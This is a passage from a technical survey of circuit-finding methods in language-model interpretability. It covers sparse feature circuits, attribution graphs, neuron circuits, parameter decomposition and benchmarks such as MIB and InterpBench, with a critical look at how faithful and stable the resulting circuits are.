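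Fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Removing a few feature nodes eliminated the performance, but achieving the same effect with neurons required removing hundreds.

This comparison favours the features, because an error node is an entire vector and can carry as much information as all the neurons at the same place. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and tested circuits without error nodes. Leaving out the residual stream errors severely limited how faithful a circuit could be, while leaving out only the attention and MLP errors reduced faithfulness less. So these circuits are faithful partly because the error nodes carry information that the features do not capture.

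Circuits small enough for people to read in full also explain less of the model's behaviour. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues raised the score threshold until 86 nodes remained, then labelled each one. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the boundary of the clause that follows it, and others promote the matching verb form. This account is plausible, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21.

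A circuit can still be useful at that level of detail. In another experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They found a circuit of 67 features for the classifier, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and switched those off. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy for profession rose from 62 to 88.5 per cent, while the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87 to 54 per cent, close to chance. Switching off 55 neurons instead raised accuracy for profession only to 75.5 per cent, even though they used the balanced data to choose the neurons.

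### Attribution graphs with linear edges

Sparse feature circuits still rely on gradient estimates, because nonlinear operations separate one feature from the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, change the model instead, so that the direct effect of one feature on another is exactly linear:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Use it in place of the model's MLPs.
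2. Run the original model on a prompt and save its attention weights and the denominators of its normalisation steps. Keep these values fixed.
3. Add error nodes that make up the difference between the true MLP outputs and the transcoder's, so that the altered model gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
4. Compute an edge from each active feature to each later feature and to the logits.

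If $a_s$ is the activation of feature $s$, its edge to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t},$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from $s$ to $t$, and $h_t$ is the input to feature $t$ before its activation function. (The sum also includes edges from the prompt's embeddings and the error nodes.) This is gradient times input with a baseline of zero, which is exact for a linear function. The sources do not interact in their effect on $h_t$, so every path from the baseline gives the same attributions, and they add up to $h_t$.

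Freezing the attention weights, however, amounts to choosing a path. An attention head multiplies a weight $w$ by a value $v$, and how the credit for the product is split between them depends on the path. Freezing $w$ at its final value gives all of the credit to $v$, as would a path that changes $w$ first and $v$ second. An attribution graph does this for every head, so it shows what information the heads move but not why they attend where they do.

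One of the paper's examples shows what this leaves out. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG". The graph connects each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the output through features that promote the word's first letter. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention weights.

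#### Where the linearity ends

The features' activation functions are still nonlinear, because each feature outputs 0 until its input passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and two earlier features contribute 0.6 each, so the input and output are both 1.2. Removing either source lowers the input to 0.6 and the output to 0, as in an AND gate. The two edges correctly add up to 1.2, but each patch effect is also 1.2. So linear edges do not make patch effects add up over longer routes. Integrated gradients would not help either. The slope is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, so the integral misses the jump and attributes only 0.1 to each source.

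The replacement model may also compute its answers differently from the original. Without error nodes or frozen values, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50 per cent of prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. Adding the error nodes makes the outputs identical on the chosen prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues note that this is like matching a curve at a single point. They therefore changed individual features in the original model and checked whether later features and the output responded as the graph predicted. The results broadly matched the graphs, with some deviations.

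A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent, but the pruned graph may still contain tens of thousands of edges. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have nevertheless replicated and extended the method, and Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, hosts their work.

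### Circuits of neurons

Training a dictionary of features takes a lot of computation and introduces errors. Arora and colleagues argue that it may be unnecessary, because earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons. Those comparisons treated the coordinates of an MLP's output as neurons. A single unit inside the MLP changes nearly all of these coordinates at once, so even a simple effect seems to involve many of them. Arora and colleagues instead scored the units inside the MLP, after the nonlinearity. On the same agreement tasks, this made circuits in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller.

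The remaining gap between neurons and SAE features closed when they replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which takes one backward pass instead of ten. Unlike the version used by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, theirs freezes the attention weights, as attribution graphs do. With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons were almost perfectly faithful, and removing those neurons eliminated nearly all of the model's performance on the task. RelP beat integrated gradients in almost every comparison, though not for SAE features in the residual stream. It also came first among the attribution methods they ran on the MIB benchmark.

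Arora and colleagues say that RelP's rule of halving the gradient through a product ensures completeness, which is true when the baseline is zero. For a product $gu$ with $g = u = 1$, gradient times input gives each factor 1, for a total of 2, while the halving rule gives each factor 1/2, for a total equal to the product's value of 1. The rule does not ensure completeness for matched prompts, because a patch may change only one factor, and the rule then gives half the true change. The agreement circuits came from matched prompts, so they were successful without completeness.

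The 200 neurons are all MLP neurons. The attention heads keep running in this test, and they carry information from the subject to the verb. The connections between the neurons are far less sparse than the neurons themselves. Starting from the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80 per cent faithfulness. They got this result with the best of three methods, a form of RelP that blocks gradients through intermediate MLPs and so measures only direct effects. RelP without this block and IG-inputs both needed more edges for the same faithfulness.

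To see whether neuron circuits can be interpreted, Arora and colleagues asked a chat version of the model questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question they found a circuit of 257 neurons, and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one that makes the model more likely to name a capital. Earlier work with cross-layer transcoders had found the same groups in a different model. For five of the six groups, scaling the activations up or down changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the group's description. On most of 50 such questions, scaling one neuron was enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital.

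This is good evidence that some individual neurons have interpretable effects, but weaker evidence about the circuit as a whole, because the explanation omits more than 200 of its neurons.

### Averaging over a dataset

The scores discussed so far mostly describe one prompt or a set of prompts with the same template. To describe how a model's features interact in general, researchers have to combine scores from many different texts. Apollo Research's reason for using the root mean square was that signed scores can cancel, but the choice of average also affects how much rare effects count. Suppose three features have these attributions over 100 inputs:

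| Attributions | Mean | Mean absolute value | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on every input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 on half the inputs, −1 on the rest | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 on one input, 0 on the rest | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Marks and colleagues use the mean, which suits matched prompts where a feature has the same role each time. On varied text, the mean would miss the second feature. Syed and colleagues average absolute values for EAP, which captures the second feature but still gives the third a low score. The root mean square gives more weight to rare, large effects. This is useful if the goal is to avoid missing an unusual mechanism, but less so if the goal is to explain typical behaviour.

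Only the mean preserves completeness. Suppose two features have attributions of 3 and 1 on one input and 1 and 3 on another. The total is 4 on both inputs, but each feature's root mean square is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, and these sum to 4.47. By the triangle inequality, the sum of the features' root mean squares is always at least the root mean square of the total. The two are equal only if the features' attributions rise and fall in proportion to each other across inputs.

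#### The Local Interaction Basis

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, used root-mean-square scores to map the interactions in whole networks. This work also came from Apollo Research. They did not train a dictionary but looked for a better set of axes for each layer:

1. Find the directions in which the layer's activations vary over the dataset, drop those with almost no variance, and rescale the rest to have equal variance.
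2. Compute the slopes of the next layer's features with respect to these directions, and rotate the axes to line up with the directions that have the most influence on the next layer. Drop those with none.
3. Use integrated gradients to attribute each feature in the next layer to the features in this one, along a straight line from zero.
4. Take the root mean square of these attributions over the dataset.

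The third step often needs no integral. Bushnaq and colleagues treat each bias as the weight on an extra activation of 1, which is scaled by $\alpha$ along the path like the other activations. A ReLU unit with input $z$ then receives $\alpha z$. Its slope is constant along the path, so the gradient at the end is enough. They also used this shortcut for GELU, where it is only an approximation, and a poor one near the function's flat point.

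To test the scores, they removed as many edges as possible, starting with those that scored lowest, while keeping the network's performance nearly unchanged. They compared their axes with those from principal component analysis (PCA), which depend only on how the activations vary. In small image classifiers, the new axes always needed fewer edges than PCA's, and in one network 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough. A single direction in each layer was almost entirely responsible for distinguishing animals from vehicles. In all five transformers trained on modular addition, the new axes needed fewer edges for attention, but they needed fewer for the MLP in only three.

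The method did not transfer to language models. In GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95 per cent of the edges with either set of axes before the loss rose by 0.1, which they consider a large increase. Their axes did slightly better in some layers, but the features were no easier to interpret than those from PCA. They could make little sense of the interactions, except for those involving a few features that track a token's position, and they found no evidence of separate modules.

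They suspect the problem was their assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions. Superposition would violate this assumption, and SAEs avoid it by using a dictionary with more features than the layer has dimensions. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against the choice of axes than against integrated gradients, since no attribution method can give interpretable edges between uninterpretable features.

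### Attribution to parameters

Activations exist only while a network runs on an input, whereas its parameters are the same for every input. Parameter decomposition therefore looks for a network's mechanisms in its weights. It writes the full list of parameters as a sum of components,

$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C,$$

such that only a few components matter on any given input. The task of attribution is to decide which ones matter.

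*Attribution-based parameter decomposition* (APD), the method of *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), makes this decision with gradients. To first order, removing component $P_c$ changes the output by

$$f(\theta - P_c) - f(\theta) \approx -\nabla_\theta f \cdot P_c,$$

which is attribution patching applied to weights. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes it, APD keeps only the components with the highest attributions and trains all of them so that these few suffice. An error in an attribution therefore affects which components the method learns. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* cautions that first-order attributions are not always accurate and suggests that integrated gradients may eventually be needed.

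The successor method dropped gradient attributions. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, call APD impractical because it takes too much computation and is too sensitive to its training settings. Their method, SPD, works with smaller pieces, each a rank-one matrix (the product of a column and a row). A separate network learns to predict each piece's causal importance on the current input, a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training then tests these predictions by experiment:

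1. Multiply each piece by a random number between $g_c$ and 1, so that an important piece stays whole and an unimportant one may shrink to nothing.
2. Run the network with the altered weights and compare its output with the original.
3. Adjust the pieces and the predictions to reduce the difference, while penalising high importance.

A saturated function shows SPD's advantage over a single gradient. Let the output be $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - (p_1 + p_2)x)$, with $p_1 = p_2 = 1$ and $x = 1$. This is an OR gate again, so both gradients are 0. A ranking by gradient may therefore discard both pieces, which lowers the output to 0. If SPD predicts an importance of 0 for both, it multiplies them by random numbers $r_1$ and $r_2$ between 0 and 1, and the output is below 1 whenever $r_1 + r_2 < 1$, which is half the time. Training therefore has to raise the predicted importance. If it sets $g_1$ to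 1, the output stays at 1 whatever the value of $r_2$. The method keeps one of the two pieces, but like other searches for small circuits, it may not reveal that the other is a backup.

Random tests can miss rare combinations of multipliers that severely change the output. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore add an adversary, which uses gradient ascent to find the multipliers that change the output most. They applied this version, called VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and obtained about 10,000 usable pieces. On average, 205 of these mattered at each token position.

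Keeping only the pieces with non-zero importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, the level that the original model had reached after 12 per cent of its training compute. The decomposition withstood a short adversarial search moderately well, with a KL divergence from the original output of 0.83 after 20 steps, but the divergence reached 25 after 160 steps. Although Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete robustness is necessarily desirable, the output still depends on some pieces that the method labels unimportant.

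VPD also addresses the attention weights that attribution graphs leave unexplained. It splits the matrices that compute queries and keys into pieces, many of which span several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues then examine which pairs of pieces make the model attend to a token. One such pair responds to "it" followed by a form of "to be". They also use gradient attributions to graph how the pieces affect one another on a given input.

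## Do the circuits hold up?

Two researchers looking for the circuit behind the same behaviour may find different edges. Errors in the gradient scores can cause this, and so can the rule for choosing edges from the scores. The model may also contain several sets of edges that explain the behaviour equally well. Better gradients would reduce only the errors in the scores, so it is worth finding out how much of the disagreement those errors cause.

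### A common benchmark

Mueller and colleagues designed MIB to compare methods on the same prompts with the same measures. It uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, and four kinds of task:

- indirect object identification (the Mary-and-John sentences);
- addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits;
- multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, such as the colour of a box that the prompt has just called brown;
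- school science questions from a dataset called ARC, in an easy and a hard set.

Every prompt has a fixed corrupted counterpart. The benchmark excludes models that do badly at a task, which leaves eleven combinations of model and task.

A circuit's faithfulness depends on its size, so MIB measures it at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the edges, the two measures are

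$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is high if the circuits do the task well. Leaving out components that push towards the wrong answer can raise it, so Mueller and colleagues build circuits for this measure from the edges with the highest positive scores. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0 if circuits of every size match the full model. It increases if a circuit does better or worse than the model, and the circuits for this measure are built from the edges with the largest absolute scores.

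Small circuits are the ones people can hope to understand, but they hardly affect either measure. With MIB's ten sizes, circuits with at most 2 per cent of the edges carry only 3.4 per cent of the total weight. A method whose circuits recovered nothing up to that size and everything above it would have a CMD of 0.03, the same score that both EAP and EAP-IG get on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small.

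The table gives the CMD for six of the eleven combinations. Lower is better, and a dash means the method took too much time or memory.

| Method | GPT-2, Mary-and-John | Qwen, Mary-and-John | Gemma, Mary-and-John | Qwen, multiple choice | Llama, multiple choice | Llama, hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.36 | – | – |
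| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.20 | – | – |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG does best on average. It scores higher than EAP on all eleven combinations for CPR, but on CMD it is better on four, worse on three and level on four. Averaging gradients therefore seems to help more with finding components that favour the right answer than with reproducing the model's overall behaviour.

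Some CPR scores are far above 1, such as EAP-IG's 3.20 for Gemma on the Mary-and-John task. The complete model has a faithfulness of 1 and gets a quarter of the weight in that score, so the incomplete circuits must average about 3.9. These circuits give the right name a much larger lead over the wrong one than the complete model does, so they poorly describe how the model reaches its answer.

Exact patching does very well on GPT-2 but badly on Qwen, even though its scores contain no approximation error. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may partly explain the poor result on Qwen. They also mention the problem of scoring edges separately. Uniform gradient sampling avoids this problem by learning a mask over all the edges together, but it is not the best method either.

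The results also depend on the replacement values. When EAP used average activations as its baseline instead of activations from the corrupted prompt, its CMD on GPT-2 rose from 0.03 to 0.29. The benchmark uses corrupted activations to test circuits, so it favours methods that use the same baseline.

### Changing the selection rule

The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop held a shared task to improve on these results. Three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

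Nikankin and colleagues worked on the choice of edges. They had noticed that an edge's EAP-IG score can be positive on some samples of prompts and negative on others, so they made three changes:

1. They drew repeated samples from the training prompts and discarded edges whose score changed sign.
2. They filled a fixed share of the circuit with the highest positive scores and the rest with the largest absolute scores.
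3. They used integer linear programming, which searches for the best circuit as a whole, instead of adding one edge at a time.

Compared with ordinary EAP-IG, the new selection rule raised the CPR for Llama on the Mary-and-John task from 2.08 to 2.39, but lowered it for Gemma from 3.20 to 3.01. The CMD changed by at most 0.01 on eight of the nine model-task combinations they entered. On the ninth, Llama's multiple-choice questions, it rose from 0.14 to 0.45. This is a larger change than any in the benchmark from replacing EAP with EAP-IG, though the task has only 50 test prompts. Changing the selection rule can matter as much as changing how scores are computed.

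Mondorf and colleagues' best entry averages the scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and edge pruning, which started from EAP-IG's scores. On GPT-2's Mary-and-John task it reached a CPR of 2.43, against 1.85 for EAP-IG and 2.30 for exact patching. Averaging helps most when the methods' errors differ, so the improvement suggests that errors in the scores still make the circuits worse. But edge pruning also evaluates edges together, which may account for part of the gain.

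Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from the embeddings to the logits. Their circuits were among the best for GPT-2 on the Mary-and-John task, with a CMD of 0.02, but their CMD for Qwen on the same task was 0.57.

Small differences in these results mean little. Arad and colleagues say that all the scores come from MIB's private test prompts, but the baseline scores they print are the ones MIB reported for its public prompts. They also did not compare running times, and no entry was best throughout.

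### Networks with a known circuit

A good faithfulness score does not show that a circuit is the mechanism the model uses. InterpBench, a collection of small transformers, allows a more direct test. Its designers trained each transformer to carry out a specified computation, so they know which components should matter.

Mueller and colleagues trained a similar model for the Mary-and-John task, with six layers of four heads. They used the AUC (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) to measure how well each method ranks the true edges above the rest:

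| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |

Here ordinary EAP-IG has no advantage over EAP. Oddly, exact patching ranks true edges below false ones most of the time. Too few examples should push the AUC towards 0.5, not far below it, so something more systematic must be wrong. The cause could be how the ranking treats negative effects, but Mueller and colleagues do not settle the question. These results also come from a single small model.

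One advantage of the AUC over CPR and CMD is that it penalises a method for overlooking a relevant edge. The alternative is to remove the circuit and measure how far performance falls, as Chen and colleagues did. Mueller and colleagues doubt that a large drop is a good sign of a complete circuit, because removing only part of one can ruin performance.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested each method on ten InterpBench tasks. They ran it 30 times on different samples of 100 prompts, and each run returned a circuit with as many edges as the known one. They then kept that circuit intact, replaced activations everywhere else with ones from other prompts, and counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model.

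EAP-IG's circuits agreed with the model at least 99.7 per cent of the time on all ten tasks. EAP's circuits averaged between 96 and 99.7 per cent agreement on eight tasks, but only 59 and 26 per cent on the other two. One would expect such occasional severe failures from a method that relies on the gradient at a single point.

The known circuits scored between 97.3 and 100 per cent, and EAP-IG's circuits scored higher on nine of the ten tasks. A circuit that differs from the mechanism can therefore reproduce the model's answers more reliably than the mechanism itself. One likely reason is that Geng and colleagues had to convert the known circuits from nodes to edges, and kept every connection leaving a relevant node. Some of these connections are probably useless, and EAP-IG's circuits could include better ones with the same total number of edges.

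### New prompts, new edges

The same experiment included four tasks in ordinary pretrained language models. On the Mary-and-John task, EAP-IG found a different circuit of 963 edges for each of the 30 samples of prompts. On average, these circuits agreed with the full model 98 per cent of the time. Two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single edge, so the count doesn't measure how much the circuits vary.

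*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measures the difference directly, using the overlap between pairs of circuits (shared edges as a fraction of those in either). The averages were:

| Model and task | Overlap | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary-and-John | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Mary-and-John | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Mary-and-John | 0.74 | 0.18 |
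| Llama-3.2-1B, Greater-Than | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.85 | 0.17 |

If two circuits have the same number of edges, an overlap of 0.89 means that about 6 per cent of each circuit's edges are missing from the other. At 0.64 this rises to 22 per cent. But the circuit error for that model and task had a standard deviation of less than 0.01, so performance hardly changed even though the edges changed a good deal. Either the edges that differ between circuits matter little, or they can replace one another.

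Some of the instability comes from using gradients. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* also compares EAP scores with exact edge effects across individual inputs. EAP's scores generally have a smaller mean and standard deviation, but their standard deviation is larger relative to the mean. For example, if an edge's exact effect averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and its EAP score averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.5 for the exact effect and 1 for EAP. EAP would then need four times as many prompts to estimate its average with the same relative precision, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. More prompts would not remove any bias in EAP's estimate of the exact effect.

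#### Averaging over paraphrases

*Beyond Patching* tries to make circuits less dependent on the wording of the prompts. Its method, Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), needs no corrupted prompts to score components:

1. Take 100 prompts for a task and write five paraphrases of each. Compute the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights, and average it over the paraphrases of each prompt.
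2. For the attention heads of each layer, and separately for its MLP, stack the 100 average gradients and apply singular value decomposition. Keep the leading directions, which account for 95 per cent of the total squared size.
3. Score each head or MLP weight matrix by its share of these directions, adjusted for its number of weights. Multiply by a measure of how far the gradients from different prompts point the same way in that layer's attention or MLP.

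Paraphrases should share the computation a task requires but differ in surface details, so averaging over them should partly cancel the effects of those details. If these effects act like independent noise, averaging over five paraphrases reduces them by a factor of about 2.2.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, *Beyond Patching* corrupted the highest-ranked heads and measured how quickly performance fell. SCA's rankings did about as well as those from EAP and EAP-IG. On four of the tasks, performance fell further within the first ten heads with SCA than with the gradient patching methods. On the Mary-and-John task, the top ten heads from both SCA and EAP-IG all belonged to the 26-head circuit that researchers had found by hand.

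These results show that one can rank heads well without corrupted prompts. They do not test stability, which would require comparing the circuits that different sets of paraphrases produce. The method scores whole heads and weight matrices, so it also does not show which connections between them matter.

### Consistent within a task, specific to it

A circuit for addition could be stable and faithful but still consist of components that the model uses for everything, in which case it would reveal little about addition. Li and Subramani tested for this on six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

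They began with the 10 per cent of nodes that score highest on each of 1,000 prompts. The task's circuit consists of the nodes that make this list for at least half of the prompts. They then computed three quantities:

- Reuse is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.
- Necessity is the extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's circuit, compared with removing a random set of components of the same size and type.
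- The specificity gap is the loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit minus the average loss from removing the circuits of the other five tasks.

They removed components by setting them to zero, and their conclusions were the same when they used average activations. They did this once with heads and MLPs as nodes and once with individual MLP neurons:

| | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
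| Reuse, heads and MLPs (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Reuse, neurons (median) | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, heads and MLPs | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Specificity gap, neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs are consistent across prompts but not specific to a task. Removing the circuit for one task damages performance on a second task about as much as removing the second task's own circuit. Circuits of neurons are task-specific, but they vary greatly from prompt to prompt. These findings hold for both EAP-IG and RelP, even though the circuits the two methods find for the same task overlap very little.

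The MLPs explain much of this. In Llama-3.2-3B they make up about 4 per cent of the nodes but as much as 41 per cent of a circuit. In the two Gemma-2 models, more than 90 per cent of the nodes in EAP-IG's circuits are MLPs. Seventeen components of the Llama model, fourteen MLPs and three attention heads, appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. One of those heads mostly attends to the beginning-of-text token.

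EAP-IG may still have been right to give these MLPs high scores. It scores an MLP only on what differs between the two prompts, whereas setting the MLP to zero removes everything it does, including work that every task needs. The test shows that the MLPs are not dedicated to one task, but not that their role in the task is small or misidentified. Li and Subramani also selected nodes rather than edges. Two tasks might use the same MLP through different connections, which a circuit of edges could capture.

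Ten per cent of the neurons in these models is about 23,000 to 35,000, and many of them probably matter very little. The 3.9 per cent reuse, although low, still corresponds to roughly 900 to 1,400 recurring neurons. The generous ten per cent cut-off does not fully explain the low reuse, because neurons were much less consistent than heads and MLPs at every circuit size.

Some results did not fit the overall pattern. Removing the neuron circuit for the Mary-and-John task did not affect accuracy on that task. The components for Boolean logic recurred across prompts, but removing them did little more damage than removing random ones. The heads and MLPs that were in the addition circuit but not in the circuit it was compared with were quite specific to addition. Removing them eliminated 95 per cent of accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks.

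Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features do not seem to hold up much better than neuron circuits. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani found that feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

*Beyond Patching* finds a difference between the early and late layers of GPT-2 small that may help explain the lack of specificity. Nine heads in the first three layers mattered for all twelve tasks it examined. Most heads that served a single task or a group of similar tasks were in the last five layers, including two heads for comparing numbers. A circuit that runs from the input to the output will usually include some of the shared early heads, so comparing only the late parts of two circuits may reveal more about how the tasks differ.

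### Can the score pick the better circuit?

All these comparisons rely on replacing the activations outside a circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) had already found that the choice of replacement changes the score. Geng and colleagues asked whether this matters when a researcher must choose between two circuits of the same size.

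For each pair, they calculated faithfulness on 100 prompts as the KL divergence between the outputs of the circuit and the full model. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the model's answer, always with replacement activations from other prompts. (For Greater-Than they counted any correct later year.) A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score gives fewer matching answers. For the circuits that automatic methods found in pretrained language models, the share of misranked pairs was:

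| Method | Activations from other prompts | Average activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP, which learns a mask | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The column headings give the replacement used for the faithfulness score. Without ties, random guessing would misrank half of the pairs, so some of these scores are not much better than chance.

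Many of the EAP-IG circuits perform almost equally well, so they are hard to rank, and the method's high figures do not mean that its circuits are worse. With activations from other prompts, the circuit that the score wrongly ranked higher matched the model's answers only 1.1 percentage points less often on average than the better one. Geng and colleagues ran 100 prompts with three replacements each, so this is a difference of about three answers in 300.

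The losses can be much larger when the score uses zeros. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made new circuits by swapping edges in and out of circuits found by hand. For Greater-Than, the share of misranked pairs rose from 4.4 per cent with activations from other prompts to 53.4 per cent with zeros. On average, the wrongly preferred circuits gave correct answers 25.5 percentage points less often.

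But they judge the scores against a test that also replaces activations. If a score based on zeros disagrees with that test, the two kinds of replacement favour different circuits, but this does not prove that activations from other prompts give the right result. Their result is more plausible, though, because they are at least values that the model normally produces.

Geng and colleagues think the misrankings come from the unusual inputs that a circuit's components receive once the rest of the model has been changed. To test this, they restored some of the intact model's activations outside the circuits for 100 misranked pairs, trying up to 50 random restorations per pair. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 of these, restoring about 5 per cent of the available groups of connections was enough. This supports their explanation, but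 with so many attempts, some close rankings would have changed anyway. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often that happens.

Statistical tests can make the criteria explicit. Li and Subramani describe a proposal by Shi and colleagues (2024) to test whether a circuit is enough to produce a behaviour, whether it is necessary for that behaviour, and whether it contains superfluous parts. Any such test must still replace the parts it removes with something, so its result can also depend on the choice of replacement.

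### Separating the causes of disagreement

One can measure the effect of score errors by applying the same selection rule to gradient scores and to exact patch effects from the same prompts. MIB nearly does this, but its exact scores came from fewer examples. Comparing two gradient methods is easier. EAP-IG and RelP rank the components of a single example so differently that much of their disagreement must arise before circuit selection.

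The effect of the selection rule is easier to isolate, because researchers can save the scores, apply several rules to them, and test the faithfulness of each resulting circuit without computing more gradients.

If the model has redundant parts, circuits found from different samples of prompts would still differ somewhat even with perfect scores and a perfect search. Either component of an OR gate is enough for a faithful circuit, and EAP-IG scores the two equally. If the circuit has room for only one, which one it includes depends on slight differences in the sample. The method then looks unstable, although the scores have barely changed.

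Comparing the scores as well as the circuits can reveal such cases. If two samples of prompts give nearly the same scores but different circuits, the edges that changed were close to the cut-off. One can then swap these edges between the circuits, and also test each circuit with both sets removed. If swapping them doesn't change performance but removing both sets lowers it, the two sets are alternatives, and an explanation of the behaviour should include both.
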